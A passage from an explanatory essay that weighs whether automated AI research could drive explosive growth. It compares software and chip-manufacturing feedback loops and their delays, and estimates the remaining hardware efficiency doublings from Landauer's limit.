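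Ord considers a similar course plausible for AI in general. Growth would start at the human pace, speed up as machines shorten the generation time, and become exponential again at a machine pace when the generation time can't fall any further. It would then level off as the technology approaches its limits.

### Faster-than-exponential growth in a fixed cycle

The table assumes that each generation is twice as good as the last. Researchers who think faster could instead make more progress in a fixed interval, so that each generation improves by more. Ord shows that growth can then be faster than exponential even if every cycle takes the same time. In his analysis, feedback that proceeds in steps normally produces faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, whereas differential equations produce it only in a narrow range of cases.

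Suppose new hardware arrives once every three years, the low end of Wei's combined estimates for building a factory and bringing it to full output. Machine researchers start with the same research input as people and run on the current generation of hardware while they improve the next. We assume they can change the design until the day the new hardware arrives, which favors the loop. The table shows the results of the equation with two exponents for three pairs of exponent values, each giving a return to research effort of 5.

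| Years from start | Ordinary two-year doubling | λ = 0.1, β = 0.02 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.1 | λ = 1, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 8 | 8.5 | 11 | 16 |
| 9 | 23 | 29 | 128 | 3,400 |
| 12 | 64 | 111 | 29,000 | 180 trillion |

For the first three years, the loop does no better than the ordinary trend, because the machines can't increase their research input until new hardware arrives. After that, the result depends mainly on λ, as it did without a delay. With λ = 1, a three-year cycle postpones the explosion by a few years and keeps the numbers finite, but they soon exceed what any physical computer could reach.

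The weak point is the size of the improvement from one generation to the next. Going from 16 times the original efficiency to 3,400 times in one step means achieving almost eight doublings without manufacturing any of the generations in between. Better circuit designs might allow part of this, because simulation predicts circuits fairly well. Manufacturing processes are much less likely to improve this way, because engineers learn from one set of wafers what to try on the next. If no generation could be more than four times as efficient as its predecessor, a three-year cycle would give a doubling time of 18 months at best.

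The outcome depends on how much researchers can learn without building anything. Circuit design has a short cycle, but its gains have been modest so far, and engineers will eventually run out of them on the same manufacturing process. Larger gains need new processes, which have the longest cycle. Ord similarly argues that AI agents can rewrite their own supporting software in seconds, but will probably run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the system changes.

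### Whether automation could outrun the bottlenecks

The share of the work that only people can do can shrink over time. If it starts at a fifth and machines take over half of the remaining human tasks in every generation, it falls to a tenth and then a twentieth, and the maximum speed-up rises from 5 times to 10 and then 20. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining human tasks fast enough.

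Their model treats the economy as a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. It also includes financial feedback, since higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

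This is a serious reply to the argument from scarce inputs, because it shows that weak automation outside software could be enough if the sectors support one another. It is a weaker reply to the argument from minimum times, because automating a technician's job doesn't make a layer of material form faster on a wafer. The six-year singularity also depends on feedback becoming arbitrarily fast, and by Ord's theorem it could not occur in a loop with a minimum generation time. Growth may still be very fast in the years before that date, as the simulation projects. Chan and colleagues add that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

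Robots might shorten the physical steps too. Chan and colleagues mention that AI could speed up robotics and so automate chip production. Trammell thinks that with better tools and robots, engineers might redesign and rebuild a factory much faster. Robots could work around the clock and install equipment without waiting for scarce specialists. But halving Wei's three to five years per factory would still leave 1.5 to 2.5 years, so robots would have to cut the time much further for the hardware loop to run nearly as fast as the software loop.

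Chan and colleagues concentrate on software partly because of this difference in speed, and partly because AI systems are improving rapidly at AI research, which makes them better at producing software advances in particular. The software loop has delays too, since training a leading system can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress. Developers can avoid some of these delays by repeatedly improving a system they have already trained. Even without doing so, they could fit 12 to 20 three-month training runs into the time it takes to build one chip factory and bring it to full output.

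Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop alone would keep progress accelerating at about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These estimates are judgements, and they are roughly in reverse order of the loops' speed. Together with the delays, they suggest that software would probably drive the early part of any acceleration, while hardware might keep it going for longer. Chan and colleagues also think that hardware improvements could make an explosion more likely.

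Progress can still be fast with a minimum generation time. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

### How many doublings physics leaves

Every operation on an ordinary computer uses energy, and physics sets a minimum. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about a thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts. That is about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation, or 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

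The number of doublings this leaves depends on how many bits each operation has to erase.

| Bits erased per operation | Possible improvement over the H100 | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 million-fold | 28 |
| 16 | 15 million-fold | 24 |
| 1,000 | 240,000-fold | 18 |

The last row is the most realistic for a conventional design, because a multiplication sends signals through many logic gates. Silicon chips will probably stop well short of it, since they also lose energy in wires and through leaking transistors, and need strong signals to avoid errors. Ord points out that even the best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits on computation. Reversible computing could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum because it avoids erasing information, but nobody has built a competitive computer that way.

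Computation per dollar has a slightly different limit, because a chip's price can fall even if its energy use does not. If an H100 costs $30,000 and runs for five years on electricity at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $2,100, or 7% of the total. If the chip were free, computation per dollar would rise about 15-fold, or almost four doublings. Any further gain would have to come from less energy per operation or cheaper electricity.

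*GATE*'s central cap on hardware efficiency amounts to about 17 doublings. The model also allows for limits on energy supply and the heat that very large amounts of computing would release. These restrict how many chips the world can run, even if each one becomes more efficient.

Seventeen doublings would take 34 years at the ordinary two-year pace, but ten years in the cycle where a fifth of the work can't speed up.
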